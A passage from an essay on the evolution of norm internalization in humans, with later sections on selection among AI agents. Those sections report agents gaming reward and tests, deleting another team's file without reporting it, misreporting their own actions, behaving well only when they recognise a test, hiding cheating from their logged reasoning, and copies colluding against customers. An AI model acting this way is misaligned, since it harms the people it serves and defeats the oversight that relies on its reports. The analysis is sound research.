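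The two sides also disagree about punishment. In a genetic model, Lehmann and others found that punishing evolves only if people inherit it together with cooperating. Boyd and colleagues tested this in cultural simulations of 128 groups of 128 people, who learned from one person whether to contribute and from another whether to punish. When copying was weak, about 30 per cent contributed and almost nobody punished. When it was strong, about 90 per cent contributed and 40 per cent punished. The simulation with strong copying also had ten times as much conflict between groups, so copying may not explain the whole increase.

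Leaders probably can't account for cultural differences between large populations. Boyd and colleagues cite a study in which researchers asked people in a Fijian village of 210 whom they would consult about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. The answers imply only a 3 to 5 per cent chance that two villagers learned from the same person.

Beheim and Bell also caution that a high F_ST doesn't always help norms that benefit the group. If a village prospers by having both potters and farmers, dividing them into separate villages raises F_ST but prevents them from benefiting from each other's work. The c/b rule applies only when the loss and the benefit don't depend on how many others cooperate, and punishment breaks that condition.

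### Measuring both sides

Researchers would have to measure both terms of the Price equation for the same trait to find out whether internalization needs competition between groups. They would need to study many neighbouring groups and record who follows norms in private, how many descendants or imitators those people leave compared with others in their group, and how much longer groups with more of them last. If people who follow norms in private do as well as others in their group, perhaps because they are trusted, internalization doesn't need competition between groups.

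If internalizers do worse than instrumental compliers, F_ST matters. Suppose they leave 0.7 per cent fewer descendants per generation, as in the original puzzle. Suppose also that groups with no internalizers fail at 1.5 per cent a year, while groups made up only of internalizers never fail. Over a 25-year generation, about 31 per cent of the groups without internalizers would fail. Competition between groups would outweigh the individual loss if F_ST for private compliance were above 0.007/0.31, or about 0.02. In Bell's study, F_ST between countries was above that threshold for survey answers and below it for genes. With these invented rates, competition between groups could sustain a conscience that people learn from those around them, but not one that they inherit genetically.

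## What human behaviour says about the models

It is much easier to find out whether people follow norms in private than how many descendants they leave as a result. Experimenters have measured how often people comply when nobody would catch them, how much they give up by complying, and what makes them stop. The explanations of internalization predict different results.

### Where the explanations disagree

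Suppose someone who is alone and unobserved has to give something up to follow a rule.

| Explanation | Does the person comply? | What if complying takes more? |
|---|---|---|
| Gintis's package of norms | Yes, if they hold the norm, even if it helps nobody | No change |
| Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis* | Only if people would benefit from everyone complying | Less compliance, unless the benefit grows too |
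| Gavrilets and Richerson's punishers | Only if the norm values the act itself as well as punishing | People drop out one by one, according to their weights |
| Odouard and colleagues' conscience that follows the group | A small minority do | Only people with a complete conscience continue |
| Delton and colleagues' caution | Yes, unless the signs that nobody will find out are very clear | Less compliance |

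The models also differ in how much they predict people will vary. In Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations, most people put a moderate weight on norms, whereas Kido and Takezawa found a split between strong internalizers and selfish people. In Alger and Weibull's theorem, selection favours the same degree of morality in everyone who faces the same assortment.

### Waiting at a red light

For *Why people follow rules* (2025), Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo ran experiments with 14,034 people, most of them American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each participant moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light and then to a finishing line. Participants started with $1 and lost 5 cents every second. The light turned green after 12 seconds, and the instructions said the rule was to wait for it. Nobody would punish a participant who went through on red, and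 nobody else gained or lost by it.

Waiting at the traffic light cost participants about half of what they could have earned, yet 70 per cent waited. When the researchers first checked that people understood the payoffs, 58 per cent waited. About 60 per cent also complied in a version without a traffic light, where the rule was to stay in a grey area until a cross disappeared, so habits from real roads can't explain much of the result.

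These results are hard to explain if people care only about a rule's consequences. *Homo moralis* would not wait, because if everyone waited, everyone would just be poorer. A motive that evolved to protect valuable relationships doesn't explain the waiting either, because no such relationship is at stake. Gintis's model fits better, because the people in it adopt norms without checking what each one is good for.

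The researchers then added other reasons to wait. Compliance rose from 55 to 61 per cent when breaking the rule also cancelled a $1 donation to the Red Cross. It was 62 per cent when people who broke the rule also faced a 10 per cent chance of losing all their earnings, and 78 per cent when that chance was 90 per cent. Even at the higher risk, more than a fifth of people broke the rule, although waiting would have earned them more on average.

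The tiny effect of the 10 per cent risk is evidence against one possible reason for waiting in the original experiment, the fear that the researchers would refuse to pay. If workers stood to lose only their earnings, waiting would make financial sense only if they thought a refusal was about as likely as not. Workers might also have feared for their standing on the website. Students in a Nottingham laboratory had no such worry, and 60 per cent of them waited, although the experimenters knew who they were.

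The rule came from the experimenters, so participants may have been obeying an authority, which Alger and colleagues treat as a separate motive from following one's own norm. The stakes were also well under a dollar. Even a perfect measure of private compliance would not show where it came from. Someone might wait because of a gene for internalizing norms, because adults praised them as a child for obeying, or because their ancestors did better by assuming somebody was watching.

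### Complying in company

Gächter and colleagues also asked people what they would do if they knew how others felt about the rule. When fewer than a fifth of others disapproved of breaking it, 35 per cent of participants followed it, compared with 56 per cent when more than four fifths disapproved. Compliance also rose, from about 28 to 56 per cent, as more of the others followed the rule.

About one in five people always waited, regardless of what others did or thought. Roughly three in ten never waited, and another three in ten waited only if enough other people followed the rule or disapproved of breaking it. The rest showed no consistent pattern. The people who always waited seem most likely to have internalized the rule. Those whose waiting depended on others were not responding to any reward or punishment, so they may also have internalized a norm, that of doing as others do. They may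 instead have just been confirming that they belonged, as in the social identity theory that Kish Bar-On and Lamm discuss.

In another experiment, participants watched recordings of up to six earlier players before deciding. Of those who saw six people go through on red, 55 per cent waited, compared with 77 per cent of those who saw nobody. When participants then played alone again, seeing only rule-breakers had made them about 12 percentage points more likely to break the rule. This resembles the model by Odouard and colleagues, in which an internalizer's conscience gradually follows the group, though a single further round can't show whether the change lasts. In *Group Identity and Peer Effects in Rule‐Following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) likewise found that examples of rule-breaking led people to break rules more.

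### Dice that nobody else can see

Lying experiments resemble the egg stall more closely, because people bring the norm of honesty with them. In *Lies in Disguise* (2013), Urs Fischbacher and Franziska Föllmi-Heusi had students roll a die in private and report the result. Students earned the number they reported in Swiss francs, except that a six earned nothing.

The researchers couldn't tell whether any particular student had lied, but they could estimate how many had. Just over 6 per cent reported a six, which earned nothing. Nobody would lie to earn nothing, and an honest person rolls a six one time in six, so about 39 per cent of the students must have been honest. About 35 per cent reported a five, which earned the most. That is roughly twice as many as chance would produce, which implies that about a fifth would lie to get the maximum. Others lied but reported only a four.

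Gächter and colleagues note that across honesty experiments, people give up about 75 per cent of what they could gain by lying. With the payoffs above, where telling the truth would bring 2.5 francs on average and a maximal lie would bring 5, people would claim about 3.1 francs on average. In experiments where people can share money with a stranger, they give up only 28 per cent of what they could keep. So people seem to follow a norm of honesty more closely than a norm of generosity.

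The students who stopped at four are hard to interpret. They may have felt that a bigger lie would be worse, or they may have thought that a four looked less suspicious. If they were protecting their reputation, then even when nobody else can see the die, we can't entirely distinguish the effect of conscience from the fear of looking dishonest.

### Estimating the weights

Other researchers have tried to measure how much weight people give each motive. Tverskoi, Guido and colleagues (*Disentangling material, social, and cognitive determinants of human behavior and beliefs*, 2022) had people in Spain play a game about a shared resource once a day for 35 days. Gavrilets, Tverskoi and colleagues (*Co-evolution of behaviour and beliefs in social dilemmas*, 2024) repeated the experiment in China and applied the same method to two Spanish experiments on preventing a disaster.

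In the resource game, six people each decide how many of their 30 points to spend on extracting from a common pool. The group does best if everyone spends 14, but self-interested players would end up spending 24. Every day the players also reported what they thought was the right amount, what they thought others considered right, and what they expected others to do. The researchers then modelled each person's choice as

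x = B₀θ + B₁y + B₂a + B₃e.

Here θ is the amount that would earn the person most, y is what they think is right, a is what they think others approve of, and e is what they expect others to spend. The B's are the weights on these four amounts. For example, suppose a player expects the others to spend 21 each, which makes spending all 30 the most profitable reply. If the player thinks 17 is right and that others approve of 18, then weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.3 lead to a choice of about 21.

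Those weights are invented, but they resemble the findings. Tverskoi and colleagues estimated that material payoff accounts for about 20 per cent of decision-making. In all the experiments, personal norms had the largest or second-largest weight, and material payoff had the smallest or second-smallest. *Personal norms — and not only social norms — shape economic behavior* (Bašić and Verrina, 2020) found that people's choices depend on their own sense of what is right as well as on what society approves of.

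People still fell short of their own standards. In Spain, they ended up spending about 21.6 points when they thought 17.4 was right, and in China 23.9 when they thought 20.4 was right. Some players in China saw a message every day explaining that the group would do best if everyone spent 14. They came to think that about 16.3 was right, four points less than players who didn't see the message, but they spent only about one point less. Players whose idea of the right amount followed the message most closely also tended to give their own norms little weight. Teaching people what is right can therefore change their opinions much more than their behaviour, a distinction Gintis's model leaves out.

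The estimates have weaknesses. In the resource game, players had to state what was right just before choosing, which may have made them want to be consistent, although the order made no significant difference in one of the disaster experiments. Players also saw what their groupmates did, so the weights don't describe how people behave when they are alone. The researchers designed the games to exclude kinship, reciprocity, reputation, punishment and competition between groups. This makes it easier to see what people care about, but the games can't show which of those forces led people to care.

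### Moderates and extremes

In supplementary results, Gavrilets and colleagues sorted players into types by their weights. In the resource game with the daily message, personal norms largely determined the choices of 15 per cent of players in Spain and 19 per cent in China. In the disaster games the figure was between 25 and 40 per cent. The largest type always consisted of people with no dominant motive. In one disaster game, 13 per cent of players acted mainly on material payoff, but no such type appeared in the others.

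These proportions look more like the moderate majority in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations than the split that Kido and Takezawa found. But the statistical method sorts people into types even when they vary smoothly, and each person's weights come from only 28 to 35 decisions. These weights also aren't on the same scale as the internalization weight w, which depends on how much value a norm places on an act, so an average w of 0.3 in a simulation does not predict any particular value of B₁.

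People who were firm about their norms weren't always the most generous. In the disaster games, each player had to give 50 of 100 points for the group to be safe. Some players hardly ever changed their view that about 50 was right, and they typically gave less than others because they refused to make up for anyone else's shortfall. This made them quite unlike the "oversocialized" people in the simulations.

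A simpler test gave more mixed results. Participants sorted 20 balls into two buckets after reading that the rule was to use the blue one. They earned 5 cents for each ball in the blue bucket and 10 cents for each in the yellow one. Among the Spanish players of the resource game, 43 per cent followed the rule for more than three quarters of the balls and 29 per cent for less than a quarter. Among players of the 2020 disaster game, about half were in between. The sample and the task, as well as people's consciences, therefore affect how extreme they appear to be.

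### When the price changes

Gavrilets and colleagues observe in their review of norm models that people may disregard personal norms when following them requires a large sacrifice. The red-light experiments don't test this directly, because waiting always cost about the same amount. Compliance fell from 70 to 58 per cent after people were asked about payoffs, but this shows only that people comply less when they are thinking about the cost. Some may have been following the rule as a default option, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) suggest in *How we learn social norms* is one way people internalize a norm. A fifth of people waited in every case, but they gave up only about 50 cents, so this is weak evidence that they would comply however much they stood to lose.

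In the ball test, each ball put in the blue bucket costs a person the same 5 cents. If each violation felt equally bad, people would put all the balls in one bucket. Splitting them fits better with the escalating guilt in Akçay and Van Cleve's model, where the first few violations cause little guilt. People might also split the balls because they were bored or undecided.

The disaster games changed the benefit of complying but not the size of a fair contribution. If a group failed to raise 300 points, its members risked losing everything. The probability of that loss was 90 per cent for two weeks and 60 per cent for the next two, or the reverse. Someone who gave a fair share in a successful group kept 50 points. If nobody gave anything, each player could expect to keep 10 points at the higher risk and 40 at the lower one. The gain from everyone complying therefore fell from 40 points to 10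 when the risk fell.

Contributions dropped at that point, and so did the amount that people thought was right to contribute. A fixed rule of paying one's share would not have changed, so the drop fits Alger's theory better, in which guilt shrinks when less is at stake for everyone. People may therefore work out some norms from their consequences and take others, such as waiting for a cross to disappear, as given.

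### Is punishing easier to internalize?

Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations suggest that people might internalize norms of punishing more readily than norms of contributing, but evidence from real people is limited. Many people give up money to punish others in laboratory games, but *Human and nonhuman norms* describes considerable disagreement about whether they do so outside such games and in non-Western societies. *Reinforcement learning of altruistic punishment differs between cultures and across the lifespan* reports that how people learn to punish varies with culture and age.

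*A norm about harvest division*, a field study in the village of Dizhengdang, found that people who farm together divide the harvest in the customary way because they want to follow tradition, not because others police them. This shows that a norm can last without much enforcement, though enforcement may have helped establish it.

A direct test would tell some participants to wait at the light and others to fine anyone who doesn't wait, with the same loss for following either rule. If more people followed the rule about fining, that would suggest people are particularly ready to internalize norms of punishment. Equal compliance would not refute the model, because the weight people place on norms could have evolved through punishment and still apply to any norm they later learned.

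### Children and twins

In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016), Schmidt, Butler and colleagues let three-year-olds watch an adult do something with unfamiliar objects once, without any teaching. When a puppet later did it differently, many of the children protested, as if the adult's way were the correct one.

We would expect this if children inherited a readiness for norms, but Heyes's point about how much children have already learned from adults applies here too. The children also gave up nothing by protesting. The experiment shows how quickly they infer a norm, but it does not test whether they would follow it when they were alone and wanted to do something else.

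In twin studies, researchers attribute part of the variation in a behaviour to genes if identical twins behave more alike than fraternal twins, who share fewer genes. In *Heritability of Ultimatum Game Responder Behavior* (2007), Wallace, Cesarini and colleagues studied people who could reject an unfair division of money, leaving both sides with nothing. Genes accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variation in which offers people rejected. In *Heritability of Cooperative Behavior in the Trust Game* (2008), Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for 10 to 20 per cent of the variation in trusting strangers and repaying their trust.

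Heritability measures the causes of differences between people, not how easily they acquire a norm. The larger figure therefore doesn't necessarily support Gavrilets and Richerson, even though rejecting an unfair offer is a form of punishment. If everyone had inherited the same internalization weight, its heritability would be zero even though it had evolved. The relevant genes may also not be specific to norms. Patient people were more likely to wait at the red light, for example, so a gene that made people more patient could make them look more principled.

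## What the models predict for populations of artificial agents

Developers and users keep some AI models and drop others, so several researchers have asked what kinds of behaviour will last among AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. Developers can separate inheritance from upbringing exactly by running identical copies of an AI model under different instructions, whereas twin studies do so only roughly. Gintis, Gavrilets and others modelled internalization in people, so applying their results to software is extrapolation, and some of their evolutionary models carry over better than others.

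### Genes, culture and fitness in software

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection needs only three conditions. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Hendrycks thinks AI systems meet all three, because agents differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new systems from old ones, and users adopt some systems more widely than others. It is enough for new agents to imitate old ones without copying them exactly.

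*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) applies the same conditions to agents that run on large language models. These agents vary in their underlying models and in their prompts, the written instructions they are given. Traits can pass from a model to its successor, or from one agent to another as they work. In their 2023 work on "machine culture", Levin Brinkmann and colleagues made the broader claim that machines now generate, transmit and select cultural variants, as summarized in *Technohybridism* (2026). According to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), people and language models also influence each other, because human preferences shape how the models behave, and the models then interact with people on a large scale.

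| In the models of internalization | Closest counterpart in software | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited disposition | A trained model and its fine-tuned variants | Published argument |
| Culture | Prompts, stored memories and rules that agents share | Partly published |
| Fitness | How many copies people run, for how long, and how many later models descend from them | Published argument |
| Material payoff (π) | Scores, sales or anything else that makes people keep a model | Extrapolation |
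| Internalization weight (w) | How much an agent would give up to follow a rule when nobody could tell | Extrapolation |

(Engineers call the numbers inside a trained model its weights, but these have nothing to do with w.)

Genes and culture are easier to tell apart than their counterparts in software. Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that AI systems will be able to inherit acquired traits. For example, a developer could train the next model on records of agents obeying a prompt, and the rule in the prompt would become part of the new model's disposition. In Gintis's model, by contrast, people can follow a norm for any length of time without it becoming a gene.

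### Natural selection or breeding

Hendrycks predicts that competition will favour selfish agents. Suppose some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them not to get caught breaking it. Agents given the second instruction have more options, so they do better whenever breaking the law is useful and nobody would notice. The first group corresponds to internalizers and the second to instrumental compliers, so this is the same puzzle that arises for people.

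Selection could also be much faster among artificial agents than among humans. In the original puzzle, the ratio of internalizers to instrumental compliers halved about every hundred generations, or about 2,500 years for humans. If a company replaced its agents every week with copies of the most successful ones, the same small disadvantage would halve the ratio in less than two years.

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that a process can meet the three conditions without being much like natural selection in the wild. Engineers make large, deliberate changes, can partly predict the effects, and borrow improvements from competitors. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which breeders choose the traits they want, including docility. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be dangerous.

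Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where that control erodes. But they are more worried about breeding. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur or milk, they point out, whereas developers select AI for cognitive capacity, and human control depends on humans being ahead in that capacity. They add that many users and hobbyists copy and modify freely available models, and that some platforms may favour agents that get past filters. Boudry quotes these passages in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and answers that chess programs far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, and that medieval farmers bred crops without any central plan. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the distinction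 will be little use to regulators until somebody says how to measure it.

What humans can see when they choose between agents matters more for norm-following than whether humans do the choosing. A dog breeder can see which puppies bite, but a customer who sees only an agent's finished work will favour agents whose work looks finished, even if the customer would object to how they did it. Hendrycks likewise lists merely appearing useful among the traits that could help a system spread.

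### What users would select

AI agents differ widely in how often they cheat, so selection has plenty of variation to act on. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures "reward hacking", in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. It covers 20 models and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 per cent, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

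Selection also requires later models to resemble earlier ones, and the evidence that they do is mixed. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that something lasting about a developer's methods affects cheating. But the cheating rates of Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 per cent, so one model's rate can be a poor predictor of another's, even when both come from the same developer.

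Whether customers would make cheating more or less common depends on how often they notice it. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 80 per cent of the time, while a cheated one always looks like a success. If customers never noticed cheating, a model that cheated as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash would seem to succeed 93 per cent of the time, and one that cheated as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra would seem to 80 per cent of the time. Customers would gradually move to the first model, even though they didn't want one that cheats. If they instead discovered half of all cheating, and each discovery hurt a model's reputation as much as a success helped it, the first model's score would drop to 30 per cent and the second's would hardly change. With these invented numbers, cheating is an advantage only if customers discover less than a tenth of it.

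### What a developer can discard

A developer can reject a model before customers use it. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its researchers had raised during internal testing, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026) reports that, in the tests, the model could take steps users hadn't asked for and misreport its own actions. OpenAI confirmed the decision, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

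OpenAI reduced the model's fitness as a public product to zero, however popular it might have been. None of the models of human evolution includes anyone with this power. Punishers in Gavrilets and Richerson's simulations can make free riding unprofitable, but they can't inspect newborns and decide which of them will have descendants. A developer can also create situations that rarely arise naturally, such as a tempting shortcut that seems unwatched, and discard every variant that takes it.

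But developers compete with each other too. Hendrycks argues that even if some developers build altruistic systems, less altruistic systems built by others will outcompete them. If strict testing delays a company's products, competition could favour lax testing just as it favours lax agents. Boudry thinks the pressure mostly favours obedient systems, because companies, regulators and customers all prefer them and developers retrain against apparent deception. OpenAI's decision fits Boudry's account, but a single case can't show which pressure is stronger.

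### Why passing a test doesn't reveal a motive

Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of an agent. A hundred have internalized a rule against cheating and never cheat. Another hundred comply instrumentally, cheating only when they are not being tested. The other 800 cheat half the time. The developer gives each variant ten tests and discards any that cheats even once. About one of the 800 survives, so the tests remove almost all the open cheaters. But all the internalizers and instrumental compliers also survive, still in equal numbers.

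More tests help only if instrumental compliers sometimes mistake a test for ordinary use. If they do so 2 per cent of the time, only about 13 in a hundred will pass a hundred tests. If they do so once in a thousand tests, about 90 will. Testing therefore removes clumsy instrumental compliers and favours those best at recognizing tests. Müller and colleagues similarly warn, and Boudry accepts, that any imperfect attempt to contain AI systems that have escaped human control would favour the ones that can get round it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

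*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) extends the objection to systems that humans do control. As AI systems become more complex, developers will have to judge them "phenotypically", by what they do, which limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures. An instrumental complier might fail in this way, behaving well for years and then badly on the one occasion when a violation would be very profitable and hard to detect.

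The low cheating rate of GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore good news about its behaviour but weak evidence about its motives. Training may have made honesty a goal in itself, the model may comply when a situation resembles a test, or it may be able enough to finish most tasks without a shortcut. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

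Tests are more informative if they vary how much an agent gives up by complying. An agent with a moderate internalization weight should start to cheat once the stakes are high enough, even if it can't be caught, whereas an instrumental complier should respond to the chance of detection. But this works only if the agent can't tell that the developer has set both the stakes and the chance of detection.

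### Motives that people and other agents could read

It might be possible to examine a software agent's motive directly. Anyone with access can inspect its code, its trained model, logs of its actions and, for many language models, the reasoning it writes out before acting. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes monitoring complete records of the model's work, including this reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company will use it, even internally.

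Frank's argument about visible consciences would then be stronger. If readable logs reduced how often egoists passed as internalizers from one time in four to one time in fifty, internalizers would do better than egoists once they made up about 1 per cent of the population, instead of 20 per cent. Internalizers might therefore persist at a much lower frequency among agents that could read each other's motives than among humans.

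The benefit lasts only while the logs remain accurate. If developers discard variants whose written reasoning mentions cheating, they favour both variants that don't cheat and variants that cheat without writing about it. The trained model itself is harder to fake because it produces the behaviour, but nobody can yet reliably find a motive in its billions of numbers. Visible spite could also be an advantage, as it can among people.

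### Copies that meet copies

Agents can check that a partner is an identical copy much more easily than they can check that it is honest. When thousands of copies of one model work together, the assortment σ may be close to 1, far higher than between human siblings. By Alger and Weibull's theorem, selection should then favour agents that choose what would be best for them if every copy did the same.

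This favours cooperation among the copies, regardless of its effect on others. Suppose one agent writes software and another reviews it. If the reviewer approves faulty work, it gives up 1 unit of payoff because of the risk to its own record, the writer gains 3, and the customer loses 10. Approving the work is advantageous if 3σ is greater than 1, so selection would discourage it between unrelated agents and encourage it between copies. The customer's loss affects selection only if the customer finds out and replaces both agents. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI that communicated and collaborated before an attack on an outside company. This shows that cooperation between agents can harm outsiders, but not that selection produced the cooperation.

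σ depends on whether partners share the particular disposition that selection is acting on. If honesty depends on the trained model, all its copies share it, but if it depends on prompts written by different customers, two copies may differ in honesty as much as two unrelated models. Assortment also matters only if people keep or drop agents according to how their encounters with each other turn out. Mixing different models in one team lowers σ and makes collusion between writers and reviewers less likely, but it also reduces the cooperation that makes the team productive.

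### Punishment when monitoring is patchy

Three punishers were enough to make everyone contribute in the ten-player public goods game, but only because they saw every free rider. If each punisher notices only half of the violations, six are needed. If each notices only a fifth, even nine are too few, because contributing still leaves an agent 0.25 worse off than free riding. An internalization weight just above 0.2 would offset this loss. Patchy monitoring therefore makes internalization more valuable to a group, because punishment alone is no longer enough.

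The calculation assumes that an instrumental complier can't predict which violations others will notice. One that can would comply when watched and cheat otherwise, and raising fines wouldn't change what it does unobserved. Random checks that look like ordinary work should therefore sustain more compliance than a larger number of recognizable ones.

Catching cheaters may also do less to discourage others than the models assume. In Henrich and Boyd's model, people copy those who do well, so seeing a rule-breaker punished makes them less likely to break the rule. But *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

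In models of humans, internalization starts more easily with a norm of punishing free riders than with a norm of contributing. A company could try to use this by training some agents to report violations. But if the reporters are copies of the agents they watch, high assortment works against the plan, because a report harms the reported copy more than it benefits the reporter.

### Goals that no longer lag

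Gintis's explanation depends on inherited goals that lag behind a changing culture. Developers can retrain a model in months or less, so its goals need not fall so far behind.

This reduces how much fitness a carrier can lose to altruism without doing worse than someone who can't internalize norms. With Gintis's numbers, the limit is 19 per cent. If retraining had already supplied most of what the useful norm teaches, so that the norm raised fitness by only 10 per cent instead of 30, the limit would fall to about 4 per cent. If the norm raised fitness by only 5 per cent, the capacity to internalize would be a net disadvantage even without altruism, because the capacity itself lowers fitness by 5 per cent.

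A trained model still stays fixed between rounds of training while customers, tools and company rules change, so an agent that readily adopts new rules from a prompt will be more useful than one that doesn't. This is closer to Simon's argument about docility than to Gintis's. Customers want software that follows instructions, and an agent that follows them without checking who benefits will also follow instructions to be considerate to outsiders. It would also follow harmful instructions, unless its developer had trained it to refuse them.

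### Agents that pick their norms

Gintis doubted that selection would produce people who internalized only the norms that benefited them, because genes can't distinguish altruistic norms from others. That argument is much weaker for agents that can read a rule and work out whom it benefits. Suppose a company tells its agents to keep tidy records and to report their own mistakes. Tidy records help an agent finish its tasks, but reporting mistakes lowers its ratings if customers mark it down for the mistakes it reports. A capable language model can tell these two kinds of rule apart, and the argument is weaker even if the model sometimes misjudges a rule.

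With Gintis's numbers, an agent that made no mistakes would be about 5 per cent fitter than one that adopted both norms. The ratio of such agents to the others would then double about every fourteen generations, or roughly every three months if the company replaced its agents weekly.

An agent that can sort norms this way won't necessarily do so. Somebody would have to train or select agents on results that the altruistic norms make worse. A developer who suspected this could check whether agents follow a rule less often once it starts to lower their ratings. The developer could also reward agents for admitting mistakes instead of penalizing them. More agents would then report their mistakes, but those that did so only for the reward would stop once hiding a mistake was worth more.

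## Experiments with populations of learning agents

Researchers have tried out several of these ideas on artificial agents that compete for survival, copy each other's instructions or punish each other. Few of the experiments were designed to study internalization. What we can learn from them about internalization depends on whether selection acted on the agents' motives or only on their behaviour, whether agents kept complying after sanctions stopped, and whether free riders could spread.

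### Selecting what agents are told

One of the simplest experiments involves no norms. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set twenty copies of a language model to work on long arithmetic problems. The copies differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer. In one market, it lost 500 if the answer was wrong. In another, it lost nothing for wrong answers but paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, an agent with a reworded copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it.

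At first, agents got 37 per cent of the answers right and wrote about 310 tokens per answer, so the average agent lost a little over 200 units a round in either market. After 25 rounds, accuracy had risen to 94 per cent in the first market. In the second, it had fallen to 10 per cent, and agents wrote about half as much. The second market did not reward mistakes, but working through a problem takes tokens, so the prompts that saved tokens also produced wrong answers. The agents never learned the payment rules and got no feedback, so none of them decided to be careless. Honesty could disappear in the same way if it takes extra work that is not rewarded.

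Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a population in which they replaced agents at random. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. The rise wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it may mean that rewording tends to make prompts more careful. If so, selection in the second market had to overcome that tendency.

Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes made no such comparison in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*. Twelve copies of one model played a game in which a donor gives away part of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount. The same two agents never met again, but donors could see how generous the recipient had been in the previous round. After twelve rounds the richer half survived, and six newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This went on for ten generations. Each agent would finish a game with the 10 units it started with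 if nobody gave anything, and with 30,720 on average if everybody always gave everything.

Cooperation grew in three of the five populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In those three, agents in the first generation gave away between 50 and 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. This looks like the kind of threshold that many models of human cooperation predict, though five runs are too few to establish one. Populations of GPT-4o got poorer in every run. In a further experiment, donors could also spend resources to destroy twice as much of a recipient's. Claude agents did this in 0.06 per cent of encounters and ended up somewhat richer than without the option. Gemini 1.5 Flash agents did it in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up much poorer.

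Every agent was instructed to finish with as many units as possible, so they all had the same selfish goal, and selection could act only on their strategies for reaching it. Selection's role is also uncertain, because Claude newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read. The model's own tendencies may therefore have raised donations.

### Selecting attitudes

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, let selection act on something closer to a motive. They simulated 512 users, each of whom picks one of three recent models and gives it a selfish or collective attitude, using words such as "opportunistic" or "altruistic". The model devises a strategy to suit the attitude and writes it as a program, which plays a twenty-round group game. Users tend to copy the model and attitude of others who earned more.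 This is close to the indirect evolutionary approach, with attitudes in place of preferences. The agents couldn't see each other's attitudes, choose their partners or punish anyone.

The table shows the final state of the populations. Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible outcome to 100 per cent for the best.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
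|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

If users had copied each other regardless of payoff, each attitude would have averaged 50 per cent. Selection therefore disfavoured the collective attitude in five of the six cases and slightly favoured it in the other.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection. When half the users are collective, a random group of four consists entirely of collective agents one time in sixteen, while a group of 64 almost never does. But contributing was also a bigger sacrifice in larger groups, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In their public goods game, the group doubles each contribution and shares it equally, so someone who contributes 1 unit loses 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group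 of 64.

Cooperation fared better in smaller populations. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), newer models' bias towards cooperation survived selection among twelve agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The paper does not establish whether population size or the type of selection explains the difference from the work on hundreds of agents. Retaliation may also matter, because an agent in a pair can withhold cooperation from a partner who cheated it, while an agent in a group of 64 can only punish the whole group.

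Some experimental designs can't test whether following norms benefits an agent. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system called EvolutionaryAgent in which agents that conform more closely to the norms are more likely to reproduce. Conformity spreads because the designers defined fitness that way, as in selective breeding.

A population can drift away from honesty even without selection. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents bid for contracts and reflect after each round on why they won or lost. Pilgrim and colleagues report that the agents came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so, although no agent replaced another.

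### Evolving a motive while agents learn

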